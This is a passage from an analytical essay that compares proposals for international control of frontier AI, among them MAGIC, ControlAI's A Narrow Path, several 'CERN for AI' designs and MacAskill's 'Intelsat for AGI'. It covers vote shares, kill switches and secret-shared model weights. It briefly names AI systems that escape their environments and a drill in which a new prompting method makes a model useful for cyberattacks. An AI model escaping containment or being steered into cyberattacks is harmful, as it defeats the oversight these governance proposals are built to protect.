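The proposal leaves out its closest precedent, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 on the international control of atomic energy. A panel of consultants drafted it for a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the panel, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The report divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or control the dangerous ones, including uranium mines and the plants that made material for bombs. Countries could do the safe work themselves, such as medical research with radioactive tracers, under licence from the authority.

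The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail if countries kept their own plants, because inspectors would have to judge whether a legal plant was secretly serving a weapons programme. If no country could legally own such a plant, finding one would prove a violation. They also thought that an authority doing the most advanced research would be better at recognising evasion than one that only policed others' work. The argument for making MAGIC exclusive is much the same. The older plan guarded more carefully against seizure, because it would have spread the authority's plants among several countries so that none could gain a decisive lead by taking those on its territory.

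Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before setting up controls, and that the veto remain. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

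The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspection and stop its own bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons for a time. Even after giving up their bombs, the Americans would still have known how to make them. Stalin had little reason to accept those terms, and American leaders, who distrusted him, had little reason to disarm first. *Harnessing AI Risk*, an essay by an advocate of global AI governance, oversimplifies this history when it blames the arms race on the Soviet refusal.

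A country behind in AI could make a similar complaint about MAGIC, since a limit on new training would leave the leader with its existing models and experienced engineers. Hausenloy and colleagues' route improves on Baruch's in one respect, because the leading country would restrict itself before asking others to sign. But going first would cost the United States more commercially than it would have in 1946, because American companies now earn a great deal from AI, while atomic bombs were not a commercial product.

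### From laboratory to regulator

Miotti developed the idea further in *Taking control*, which the bibliography of *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists as co-written with Akash Wasil. In this version, MAGIC would also set the compute limits and update them as algorithms improved. Companies could train models in a middle band below the level reserved for MAGIC if they convinced a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.

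Combining research with regulation would mean that the people setting the rules understood the technology, the advantage the consultants saw in 1946. It would also create a conflict of interest, because MAGIC would decide where its own monopoly began and approve the regulators who judged everyone else. *Taking control* would let world leaders and MAGIC's researchers decide to build more powerful systems once they had compelling evidence of safety, but it does not explain what would happen if they disagreed.

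MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", an emergency system for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Officials would watch for signs of danger, alert MAGIC and the relevant governments, and then order the developer or its computing provider to stop. They would rehearse this every few months. In one suggested drill, officials would imagine that a new way of prompting ChatGPT had made it useful for dangerous cyberattacks, and work with OpenAI to take it offline for a few minutes. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a government can get a model withdrawn worldwide. It is less clear whether such an order would work against a company that refused or a model that had already spread.

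*Taking control* set an ambitious timetable. One leading country would impose a national limit and build a kill switch, governments would see a draft treaty six months after the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and most major AI powers would sign within a year of that summit. The next summit met in Seoul six months later, but there was no such treaty to sign. Miotti points to public support, including a British poll commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI. In that poll, 78% of respondents favoured a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, and 74% wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. These results don't show whether people would want one laboratory to have the right to build superhuman AI.

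### *A Narrow Path* and its international laboratory

ControlAI published a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. It has three phases, and the international laboratory does not appear in the first. Phase 0 is meant to prevent superintelligence for twenty years through national laws. These laws would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environments, and require licences for models above a certain size. Regulators could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Phase 1 would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states from destroying the system. Phase 2 would develop the science needed for powerful AI under human control.

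The laboratory in *A Narrow Path* is called GUARD. It belongs to Phase 1 and does alignment research, which means finding out how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. One reader in the online discussion of the proposal understood it as a single state-backed project with a ban on competitors, which would make GUARD a successor to MAGIC. The same reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and paid access to its models, so that industry would object less. That would help pay for the laboratory, but it would also bring back some of the commercial pressure that a monopoly is supposed to remove. The larger change from MAGIC is that companies work under national licences and prohibitions before an international laboratory exists, whereas the 2023 proposal creates the laboratory and the moratorium together.

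When a reader objected that Phase 0's rule against AI improving AI would be too unpopular or too weak, ControlAI replied that the rule covered only "found systems", meaning programs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a human programmer. Another reader pointed out that this describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today. The exemption for ordinary software therefore does little to reduce the rule's cost to AI companies.

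### Would it work in China?

Phase 0 relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians. A critic who examined the plan in a policy exercise co-hosted by ControlAI argues that this misjudges China's one-party system. Chinese regulators answer to the Party and the state, which may want an AI company to succeed, and the companies have few internal bodies strong enough to object. Local officials are also a problem because their careers depend on growth and investment. After China began its campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials might do the same to protect a prized data centre in their province.

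The critic does not rule out a treaty with China, and thinks the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be the greater obstacle. The critic suggests China's civil nuclear industry as a model, where regulators are competent but not independent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside them. An AI treaty could be verified in a similar way, by inspectors from the central government or from abroad who do not answer to local officials.

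This criticism applies more strongly to national licensing than to a single laboratory. A regulator that grants licences must weigh complicated evidence about a favoured company, and a little political pressure can change the decision unnoticed. Under a worldwide monopoly, inspectors would mainly need to check that no large training run was taking place, which is harder to misreport to a foreign visitor. The problem is not limited to China. Conner's worry about a president who favours one AI company over another is also about regulators who lack independence, in this case American ones.

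The critic also objects that a national government might itself abandon the treaty. China has reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but less once it can make enough of its own, and either power might then decide that reaching advanced AI first matters more than the treaty. ControlAI's answer is that the institutions of Phase 1 are meant to prevent such a collapse. The critic thinks they come too late and the treaty should offer rewards from the start, such as a prominent role in GUARD or exclusive use of the best models that have passed safety tests. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a later campaign to prevent superintelligence, also begins with national laws and leaves the treaty until enough countries agree, so it would face the same difficulty.

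## Publicly funded joint laboratories: the "CERN for AI" designs

Advocates of a single AI laboratory often compare it with CERN, the European physics centre near Geneva. European governments founded CERN by treaty in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build. According to Chatham House, CERN had 23 member countries in mid-2024, which pay for it with public money and run it through a council in which each has one vote. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public.

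CERN's convention does not give it a monopoly on particle physics. The United States ran a rival collider, the Tevatron, near Chicago until 2011, and any country with enough money may build its own. CERN leads its field because few others can pay for such machines.

Plans that borrow CERN's name therefore differ greatly, depending on whether they forbid anyone else to do the work. MAGIC would forbid it, although *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, an article promoting the plan, compares it with CERN. Most other plans with the CERN label would let outsiders do the work or do not settle the question. In a 2023 course project comparing CERN with the AI proposals, Wright called some of them vague and found it unclear whether they aimed at safer AI or more capable AI.

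### Four published designs

The European plan is the most detailed. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed pooling AI resources "similar to the approach taken with CERN", according to *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The Centre's first report on the idea, *CERN for AI*, called for €35 billion over three years, with one site for the researchers and up to five for the computers. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then set out a design for the institution.

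Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a looser version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants companies and countries to gradually merge their most advanced work into one civilian project.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes a laboratory for countries other than the United States and China. It calls these countries "AI bridge powers", meaning that they have researchers, data and computers but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

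Ho and colleagues' *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), the oldest of the four, describes two collaborative bodies. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire AI systems and distribute them to societies that would otherwise go without, and an AI Safety Project would speed up technical safety research.

| Design | Budget | Members | Tasks | Openness and security | May outsiders do the same work? |
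|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | €30–35 billion over three years | EU and EEA states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada, with a lower tier for others | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, from basic research to applications and hardware | Open models while risks are low; two security tiers | Yes |
| Brundage | No figure | A small coalition, ideally led by the US, that later includes China | Secure data centres, then safety research, then AI well beyond human level, then worldwide distribution | Public plans and risk limits; secret weights and perhaps algorithms | Undecided |
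| Abecassis and colleagues | No total | Mid-sized economies outside the US and China | Competitive frontier models | Research shared among members, models probably under licence | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues: Frontier AI Collaborative | No figure | No list | Acquiring AI systems and distributing them to underserved societies | Wide access is the purpose | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues: AI Safety Project | No figure | No list | Technical safety research | Needs access to other developers' models | Yes |

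Secrecy is the clearest departure from CERN. Petropoulos and colleagues would have the laboratory publish its models at first, so that small firms could build on them. Once models became too dangerous to publish, vetted companies could license the weights in exchange for funding research. For the most dangerous models, the laboratory would keep the weights and sell access. These licences would let companies use existing models but would not regulate who may train new ones. Brundage wants the project to be able to protect its weights from the most capable thieves before the partners pool anything that would make AI more powerful. He might also let each team know only some of the algorithms, so that one defector could not take everything, but he worries that too much of this would make outsiders trust the project less.

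Countries would also have a less equal say in the European laboratory than at CERN, because their votes on its board would depend partly on how much they paid. Companies could advise but not vote. The board would choose the director and approve major model releases, advised by two panels of independent experts. At least a quarter of the money and computing power would go to basic research, because the designers expect the laboratory to drift towards quick results otherwise.

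They prefer to set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU research partnership that can include companies and non-EU countries, because a new treaty could take years. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. It then had trouble hiring and, according to European auditors, still had only 36 staff in 2023. Hiring that slowly would be a serious problem for a laboratory competing with OpenAI for researchers.

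### Why these laboratories would be competitors

Under these designs, no developer would need a licence for the top tier. The EU can set up a Joint Undertaking to do research, but that gives it no power to stop other developers' research. Google and OpenAI could carry on as before, and the joint laboratory would be one more developer, under public control.

Abecassis and colleagues want a joint laboratory that can compete at the frontier. They think countries without frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners could cut them off, or use less AI and fall behind. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic cut off foreign users seven months after they published this warning. A scheme that reserved the top tier for a few American companies would make permanent the dependence they want to escape.

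A joint laboratory probably could not keep up with the leading companies. The budget for the European design is €10–12 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI alone has committed to compute in 2026. Existing European schemes are much smaller. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the EU will invest at most €400 million in each of its "AI Factories", enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, when OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece on the news site Science|Business, supporters of a real CERN for AI complain that the Commission is diluting the term.

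Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, while the cost of the chip cluster it runs on will rise from $3 billion to nearly $21 billion. These projections assume that past growth continues and may be too low, since the paper also reports that Dario Amodei expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. The bridge powers also start with far fewer chips. In the clusters that Epoch AI had catalogued by October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, and the United States had about 1.08 million. The EU plans five sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap if they all worked on one project. However, most of those chips would be American, so the US government could stop the project by refusing to export them.

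Both papers cite DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier with much less money, as evidence that better methods can make up for a lack of scale. Abecassis and colleagues also hope to bring researchers home. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous because it includes people born in other countries who have spent their whole careers in California.

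Even with enough money, such a laboratory would be in an awkward position on safety. If it stayed behind the companies, it would have to study their most dangerous models with whatever information they chose to share. Chatham House raises this problem, and Ho and colleagues list access to models as a hurdle for their AI Safety Project. If it caught up, the companies would have another rival, and the laboratory could not pause for long without falling behind again. Petropoulos and colleagues hope its safety rules would set an example and start a "race to the top", but companies would be free to ignore it. Chatham House suggests that a laboratory that did not try to compete could still develop safety benchmarks and auditing tools, which profit-driven companies may not supply enough of.

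Brundage's version comes closest to a licensing scheme, because he wants the joint project to get far ahead of everyone else and use its lead to slow down when safety requires it. Companies would join in steps, so that none took a large risk at any one time. One might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. He writes that competing with the project "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far along it is. He admits that the number and skill of outside competitors would limit how long the project could slow down.

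Whether a lead can replace a ban depends on what makes AI dangerous. If the danger is that one developer's systems are stronger than everyone else's defences, a responsible project with a large lead could use its own systems to protect people. But if any model above a certain level could help someone make a biological weapon, a better model elsewhere may not protect people much, and somebody has to keep outsiders below that level. Brundage cannot rule this out, and he suspects that the ability to design new biological weapons is dangerous no matter how much AI is used for defence. That seems a strong reason to settle the legal question he leaves open.

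### What would turn a joint laboratory into a licence holder

Governments would have to forbid everyone else from doing the same work. Cambridge researcher Belfield (2025) describes most of the measures this would take. National laws could require risk assessments and approval in advance, and reports on data centre use. An International AI Agency would monitor and harmonise these national systems, and a Secure Chips Agreement would keep advanced chips from countries without an adequate system. Belfield would then give frontier training to a joint project of the United States and its allies, a type of plan that can bar outsiders.

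An open licensing system also requires advance approval, so to make the laboratory the only developer allowed to train above the line, the law would have to reserve approval for it. Governments would also have to decide what to do about companies that already do so, such as buying them out, moving their staff into the laboratory or restricting them to smaller models. The authority that grants approval should probably be separate from the laboratory, or it would have the same conflict of interest as Miotti's MAGIC.

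Neither the European group nor the bridge powers could do all this alone. The leading companies are American, so a European ban would mainly affect developers such as Mistral that are already behind. Europe has one strong means of pressure, ASML's chip-making machines, but using it to shut down American laboratories would be far more hostile than building a rival, and none of these proposals includes it.

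### Does the idea distract from inspection?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think governments should put their effort into something other than a joint laboratory. One critic, who helped draft an international call for "red lines" that AI developers must not cross, argues that enforcement and political will are missing and that more research will not supply them. The critic thinks politicians would most likely fund a new laboratory that tries to catch up, probably from two or three generations behind, which would do little for safety. The critic also thinks that a pause followed by a merger of the leading companies would help but is unrealistic, and that a centre that only did safety research would not change the companies' incentives. The critic therefore wants a treaty on red lines now, followed by an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify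 compliance.

Nuclear governance developed in the opposite order from the one the critic claims. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature and gave the agency its main inspection task. The Montreal Protocol is a better example of the critic's order, since countries agreed on controls first and strengthened them later.

The critic opposes a joint laboratory that would add to the competition, but would support one that brought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together and came with a credible pause. The critic does not expect this, believing that the companies' leaders have too much ego to merge and that even Mistral would resist.

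At least one of those leaders, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has sounded willing. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his answer, "I think so", and his hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. His offer commits him to very little because it depends on every other big company, but it is the kind the critic's condition would need.

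Belfield answers the critic by arguing that governments need both an inspectorate and a joint laboratory, which would reinforce each other. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* summarises the project in which he proposes them. Only countries that accepted verifiable rules could accumulate large amounts of computing power, and the laboratory would do the frontier training. Countries that gave up their own large training runs could share in the results.

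Others doubt that an inspectorate would be enough. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that Iran's case shows such a body could not prevent international crises over AI by itself. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, gives a similar warning based on the difficulties the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate have had with Iran, Syria and Russia. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to hold. These are good reasons not to rely on inspection alone, but they don't show that a joint laboratory would do better, since an exclusive one would need the same inspectors.

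A stronger reply is that inspectors need science that does not exist yet. Petropoulos and colleagues stress that making advanced AI safe and reliable is still an unsolved scientific problem. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, would put international research first, and observes that a US Senate roadmap for AI policy favoured innovation over investment in research on risks. Inspectors can count chips and FLOP without this research, so its absence is no reason to delay a cap on training, but they would need it to judge whether anyone should be allowed above the cap.

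The laboratory also may not take effort away from the inspectorate. Its European supporters mainly want economic competitiveness and independence from American technology. If they gave up the idea, they would probably spend the money on another industrial project, and few would turn to negotiating an AI treaty.

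## A project owned by allied states that hires the companies: "Intelsat for AGI"

In a plan written for Forethought, William MacAskill proposes that allied governments own a project to build AGI and forbid frontier training outside it. They would pay one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models. This would avoid much of the recruiting and data centre construction that a joint public laboratory would have to do before it could train anything. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

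### How Intelsat worked

In May 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to a moon landing and a worldwide system of communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T was already planning its own network, which would have served mainly rich countries. Kennedy's government wanted one that also reached developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its fifteen-member board, to set up the system with other countries.

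According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, American officials kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations because they expected those countries to demand one vote each and feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement.

Members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid, and their votes matched their payments, as the text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out. The negotiators based the shares on estimates of telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 61%. (Forethought's figure is 60.1%, but that cannot be right if, as it also reports, the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Later members could take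 up to 17% and reduce everyone else's share in proportion, and 60.1 × 0.83 is only 49.9.)

The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. On fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, the winning side needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's own vote, so the Americans had to persuade some allies. On certain urgent matters, this margin fell to 8.5 points if the members could not agree within sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that many, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. The members made most decisions unanimously.

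COMSAT managed the system and used competitive bidding to hire the companies that built it. When bids were equally good, it tried to spread the contracts among members in line with their payments. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A participant in the later negotiations told the COMSAT History Project that the early organisation had been "very much a creature of the United States".

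The other members accepted this because the Americans had promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself over the next six years. Intelsat also lost its near-monopoly, which had depended partly on American rockets. From 1965 the US government refused to launch rival communications satellites, but Europe developed its own launcher, Ariane, in 1979, and its regional organisation Eutelsat put up its first satellite in 1983. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete in 1984, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

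### What MacAskill would set up

Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because their companies are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries and large companies could buy in later.

Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project, but MacAskill gives this ban different scopes in different places. In his summary, it covers all frontier training. A more detailed passage limits it to frontier models for AI research and development. His draft treaty would let a member approve a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP on its territory if the project consented and inspectors could verify that the developer was not giving the model the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful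 extent. The draft would therefore reserve that dangerous capability for the project and license other large models case by case.

MacAskill's case for the narrower version is in a companion note summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). The note argues for limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting, which would give companies less reason to oppose the project. It concedes that separating capabilities this way may not be technically possible. A model that writes excellent software and reasons well about experiments already has most of the skills of an AI researcher, and developers would struggle to remove those skills without also removing abilities that customers pay for.

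The companies would work under contract, and the project would own the models and the other results. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, whereas the Multinational AGI Consortium would start cautiously. MacAskill admits that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but he accepts this because a large lead would let the project slow down later.

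Countries outside the project could be "in good standing" if they had verifiably not trained models above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and had not attacked members, for example through cyberattacks. Those countries could pay for access to some of the project's models, would have the right to trade in AI products, and would get a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the project's equity, half split equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, the equal half would give each of them roughly 0.026%. China, with about 17% of the world's people, would get another 0.85% for its population. Members would bar countries that broke the rules from all AI-related trade.

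### Counting the votes

The United States would invest 52% of the money and receive 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together receive 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52 points. Major decisions would need two thirds. In the draft treaty, these include which company gets the contract, what limits the developers build into a model's behaviour, when to deploy it or release its weights, and which outsiders are in good standing. The other founders would have 15 points, bringing the founders' total to 67, just over the 66.7 needed. Everyone else would have at most 33 and could not block them. But if a founder with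 more than a third of a point dissented, the United States would need votes from later members.

These sums assume that every share counts towards the total, including shares that carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project left their shares out of the count, the total would fall to 77 and the American share would rise to 52/77, or 67.5%. The United States could then pass major decisions without any ally's support.

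MacAskill's draft treaty does not settle how to count. It makes votes proportional to equity and denies them to companies, but leaves open whether the companies' shares stay in the total. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. It probably doesn't for non-members, since MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The result depends heavily on these choices:

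| Shares that count towards the total | Total | American share | Could the United States reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States could act alone whenever the total was 78 or less, because 52 is two thirds of 78. If unsold shares did not count toward the total, it could act alone at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23%.

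Elsewhere MacAskill gives the United States "52% of votes", which suggests that he means to count all shares, including those without votes. That would cause the opposite problem, because the shares without votes would in effect always count against major decisions. If companies held all 23%, a major decision would need 66.7 of the remaining 77 points, or nearly 87% of the votes that could be cast.

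He does have a separate safeguard, which requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would therefore need five allies however the project counted equity, and any four founders could block a decision. But this rule appears only in the main text, not in the draft treaty, so a government that started from the draft could lose the one check that binds the United States in every case. Intelsat's negotiators solved the problem more simply by setting the requirement a fixed number of points above the largest member's vote, so the Americans always needed allies, whatever their share.

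The list of major decisions omits changes to the 10²⁷ threshold and approval of particular training runs outside the project, so the United States could apparently decide both by simple majority. It could license an American company to train above the threshold even if every other founder objected. The project's "responsible scaling policy", its rules on the safety measures it needs before building more capable systems, would require a two-thirds majority, but that might restrain the project's own work more than the licences it gave to others.

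### Kill switches and divided weights

Voting rules would not help the allies if the United States took over the data centres once it had AGI. MacAskill proposes putting half of the computing power in other founding countries and giving every founding country's leader access to kill switches for the data centres. He does not explain whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, a single mistaken or hacked government could stop the whole project. If several leaders had to act together, a seizure might succeed before they agreed.

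MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse such switches. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he offers a milder arrangement, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its share if others broke the agreement. The United States might find that easier to accept, but if the other founders destroyed their chips, it would still have more than enough to run a finished model.

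The plan therefore also protects the weights. The project would encrypt them and divide them among the founders so that nobody could decrypt them without the agreement of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method that works as follows. To protect a secret number *s* so that any *k* people can recover it, the project picks a random polynomial

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

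and gives person number *i* the value *f*(*i*). Any *k* of these values are enough to work out the polynomial, and *f*(0) is the secret. With *k* − 1 values, every possible secret fits equally well, provided the calculation uses a suitable finite set of numbers. For nine founders and a threshold of six, the polynomial has degree five, and five governments that pooled their values would learn nothing. In practice the project would probably split a short decryption key this way, since the weights themselves are very large.

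If each founder held one value, six of the eight other founders could unlock the weights without the United States, even though it could block any vote. The Americans would surely object. The project could make their participation necessary by splitting the key in two, giving one half to Washington and sharing the other among the allies so that any five could reconstruct it.

A more serious weakness is that splitting the key protects only stored copies of the weights. Chips need usable weights to train or run a model, so a government that controlled a working data centre might still copy them from its machines. MacAskill proposes this part of the plan only if it is technically feasible. His draft treaty omits the kill switches and the divided weights, as well as the founders' two-thirds rule.

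### Belfield's partnership and the supply of chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar alliance, the US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership, but relies on the supply of chips instead of MacAskill's ban. The partnership is the last of his four institutions, after national regulation, the International AI Agency and the Secure Chips Agreement.

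In all four, access to chips is the reward for accepting limits. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. A country that lost access to them under the Secure Chips Agreement could regain it by bringing its regulation up to standard. The joint project would start with one pilot cluster and one model. If that went well, chip makers would sell their newest products to the project first, and eventually perhaps only to it. The project would pass older chips on to licensed companies in member countries. Private developers could then join the project, train smaller models or build on the project's models.

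Belfield stresses that this would not ban private developers from frontier training. The companies would keep the chips they already had. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about a week at full use, so cutting off new chips would not keep the company below MacAskill's threshold. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which Belfield thinks is possible by 2030, would take the same chips about 22 months. His method would push private developers away from the frontier slowly, and only as long as new chips kept improving quickly and better algorithms did not make up for older chips.

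The allies would have less control than under MacAskill's plan. Belfield considers consensus, simple majority and votes weighted by contribution, as at the World Bank, and thinks all three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects Washington to make the decisions and consult the others, who could object or leave. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. He compares the arrangement with the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads, allied firms work as subcontractors, and the size of a country's contribution affects its access to the technology. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

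Belfield's list of likely members includes Taiwan and France, which are not among MacAskill's founders. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to improve the chances that China will join, even though his plan chooses members partly for their place in the chip supply chain and TSMC is Taiwanese. Taiwan could buy equity later under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for providing factories.

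### Would the United States agree?

MacAskill argues that the project is feasible mainly because the United States would give up very little. It would run the project day to day and need its allies only for major decisions. In return, it would get priority access to the best chips, foreign researchers who might not work for a purely American project, and help paying for it. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, the other founders would contribute $150 billion, or about $19 billion each on average, and the United States $520 billion. The $150 billion would be a useful saving, but probably not enough on its own to persuade Washington to share control.

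The allies could also apply pressure. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chip-making machines, and others could close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. MacAskill thinks these threats need not be very credible, because the allies would be asking for so little. Belfield is more doubtful about a rival project, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China.

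Intelsat shows that the United States has shared a strategic technology when it could have acted alone. Countries signed the interim agreement only two years after COMSAT was created. However, the Americans needed other countries' consent because satellites were of little use without foreign ground stations and internationally agreed radio frequencies. An AI company needs neither to sell its services over the internet. The allies have more power over the supply of equipment than they had in 1964, but Forethought points out that stronger allies may also hold out for better terms and slow the negotiations. Armed forces built their own satellite systems alongside Intelsat, but the same general AI model could serve both businesses and armies, so American officials would be more reluctant to share it.

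Renegotiation would also be worth less to the allies. In 1964 European governments expected the American lead to shrink, so they could accept poor terms and wait. MacAskill's draft puts off the permanent agreement until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI made the United States much stronger by then, the country might have no reason to accept a smaller share.

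MacAskill thinks a project is most likely if American leaders believe that AI will soon speed up its own development dramatically. But he thinks they will more likely see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, and then sharing costs would be the stronger selling point. He has also become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks the acceleration may be milder than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people intend.

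Belfield ranks his partnership against a private project and a purely American one on seven criteria. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resisting misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. The ranks are his judgements, not measurements. The feasibility rank is consistent with MacAskill's view, since he claims only that his own plan is unusually feasible for an international project.

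### China outside the founding group

Neither plan gives China a founding place. MacAskill assumes that the United States would refuse to give it one, and Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project would be neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage and the military value of advanced AI.

MacAskill would invite China to buy equity later, but China could never block the founders if they agreed with each other. Even if it bought the entire 23%, and all the equity reserved for countries in good standing carried votes and sided with it, it would have 33% of the vote and need more than 33.3%. If China stayed outside in good standing, it would have to stop its companies from training above 10²⁷ FLOP. In return, it would get less than 1% of the equity, paid access to some models and a promise of respect for its sovereignty. Only members would have the right to buy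 frontier chips. The penalty for refusing would be exclusion from AI-related trade, but the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, so a large part of that penalty is already in place.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small, and Intelsat could ignore it because a second satellite network put nobody in danger. A Chinese AI project would be much harder to ignore. Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites, and a dangerous model trained in China could harm people in member countries. It would also pressure the allied project to hurry, and MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly to relieve that pressure.

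Belfield expects a joint project to frighten China less than an American one, because Washington would struggle to secretly enlist allies and companies in a surprise attack. The project could share edited risk assessments and perhaps admit inspectors, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear treaties. His Secure Chips Agreement could also let China regain access to advanced chips if it accepted approved oversight of its own developers. But he thinks the agency approving that oversight would probably consist of American allies, so China would have to submit to inspection by a body it could not join.

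## A few licensed companies, and the approvals the United States imposed in 2026

MacAskill and Belfield would hand frontier training to a project led by allied governments. Other proposals would leave it with private companies but require them to get government permission. Governments would then not have to build or run a laboratory, but they would have to supervise companies that understand the technology better than most officials do and earn money by moving fast.

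### A regulator with three kinds of licence

The simplest plan of this type is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments. Several countries already have AI safety institutes that study advanced models, and ControlAI wants to turn these institutes into independent regulators.

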